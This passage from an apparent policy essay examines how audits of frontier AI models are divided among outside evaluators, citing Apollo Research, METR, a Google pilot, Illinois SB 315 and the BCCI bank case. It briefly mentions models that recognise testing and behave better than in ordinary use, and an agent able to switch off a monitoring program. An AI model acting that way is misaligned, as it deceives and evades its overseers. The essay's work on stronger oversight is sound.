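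Different organisations also need different depths of access. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. An evaluator who reads only the answers may therefore see good behaviour that would not continue in ordinary use. If one organisation had the internals and another had the records of ordinary use, someone would still need to compare the two.

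Secrecy can protect an evaluation when the evaluator controls what is kept secret. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the prompts an outside evaluator uses to test its model. Google therefore can't train the model to pass those particular tests. This hides the evaluation from the party being tested without hiding evidence from the evaluator, as does shuffling the parts of a response after the system has written it.

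None of these arrangements deliberately divides evidence about one AI system among several outside organisations so that none has the whole, and no clear case of such a division seems to be on public record. Outside evaluators have had different access because of their different expertise, separate agreements and the companies' concerns about confidentiality. METR combined its own findings across four companies, but when several organisations examine one model, the company under examination may be the only party able to combine everything they found. OpenAI's published account of GPT-5, for example, includes a section on METR's evaluation.

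### What Illinois will require

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require developers of the largest AI models to have an independent audit every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. This requirement goes further than the laws in California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

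The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the Act. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. The auditor's report must describe the information reviewed, and a lead auditor must sign it. An auditor with only half the relevant material would therefore have to sign its conclusion and disclose the information behind it.

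The Act leaves some room for disagreement because its audit provisions do not specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary", or what the auditor should do if the developer refuses a request. They guarantee access to materials but do not mention interviews with staff, whereas the IAASB requires management to agree to give auditors unrestricted access to the people they need.

A developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These measures protect trade secrets and security, but they could make it harder to find faults that only show when parts are compared. An auditor who reads the monitoring policy on Monday and the incident records on Thursday, without notes, has to spot any contradiction between them from memory. One solution would be to let auditors take full notes that stay on the premises.

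The audit covers compliance with the Act, including whether developers follow their own published safety plans. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe. The state receives a redacted copy of the report, so the developer and the auditor may be the only ones who see the full text.

### Who draws the boundaries, and who answers for the whole

The arrangements differ most in how much control they leave to the organisation under examination.

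| Arrangement | Who decides what each auditor examines | Who may compare the parts | Who answers for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCCI before 1987 | The bank | No auditor with access to both main banks | No auditor with access to everything |
| Group audit under the IAASB's rules | The group auditor | The group auditor | The group auditor |
| French joint audit | The two firms together | Both firms | Both firms |
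| METR's 2026 pilot | METR and each company, by agreement | METR | METR |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Auditor and developer, within the Act's limits | The auditor, under the developer's security rules | The lead auditor |

An AI developer can have good reasons to limit access, since a single outside organisation that held its security plans, training methods and unreleased models would be an attractive target for thieves. But the developer should not decide how to divide the material, because it also knows where the embarrassing evidence is. It could list what it considers too sensitive to share widely, and an independent lead evaluator could decide which organisation examines each item. The lead evaluator would also need to ask what the list omits. The bank BCCI, for example, hid part of its fraud in its affiliate ICIC and in files whose existence it had not disclosed.

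Separate evaluators also need permission to talk to one another. If each signs an agreement to discuss its findings only with the developer, two organisations could each find part of a serious problem and have no lawful way to combine what they know. Their contracts could instead let them ask one another questions through the lead evaluator. As with the treatment plan, it would be safer to exchange specific facts and records than reassuring summaries. If one organisation found that an agent could switch off a monitoring program, it could ask another which machines relied on that program alone.

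Someone also has to be responsible for the overall conclusion and have the power to say that the evidence is insufficient. Price Waterhouse was responsible for auditing the whole of BCCI from 1987 but repeatedly accepted promises in place of evidence. A lead evaluator could more easily refuse such promises if the developer could neither end the contract because of an unfavourable finding nor withdraw without public notice. A second organisation with its own access to everything could make the lead evaluator harder to pressure. The two could record their conclusions separately before comparing them, to reduce the temptation to rely on each other.
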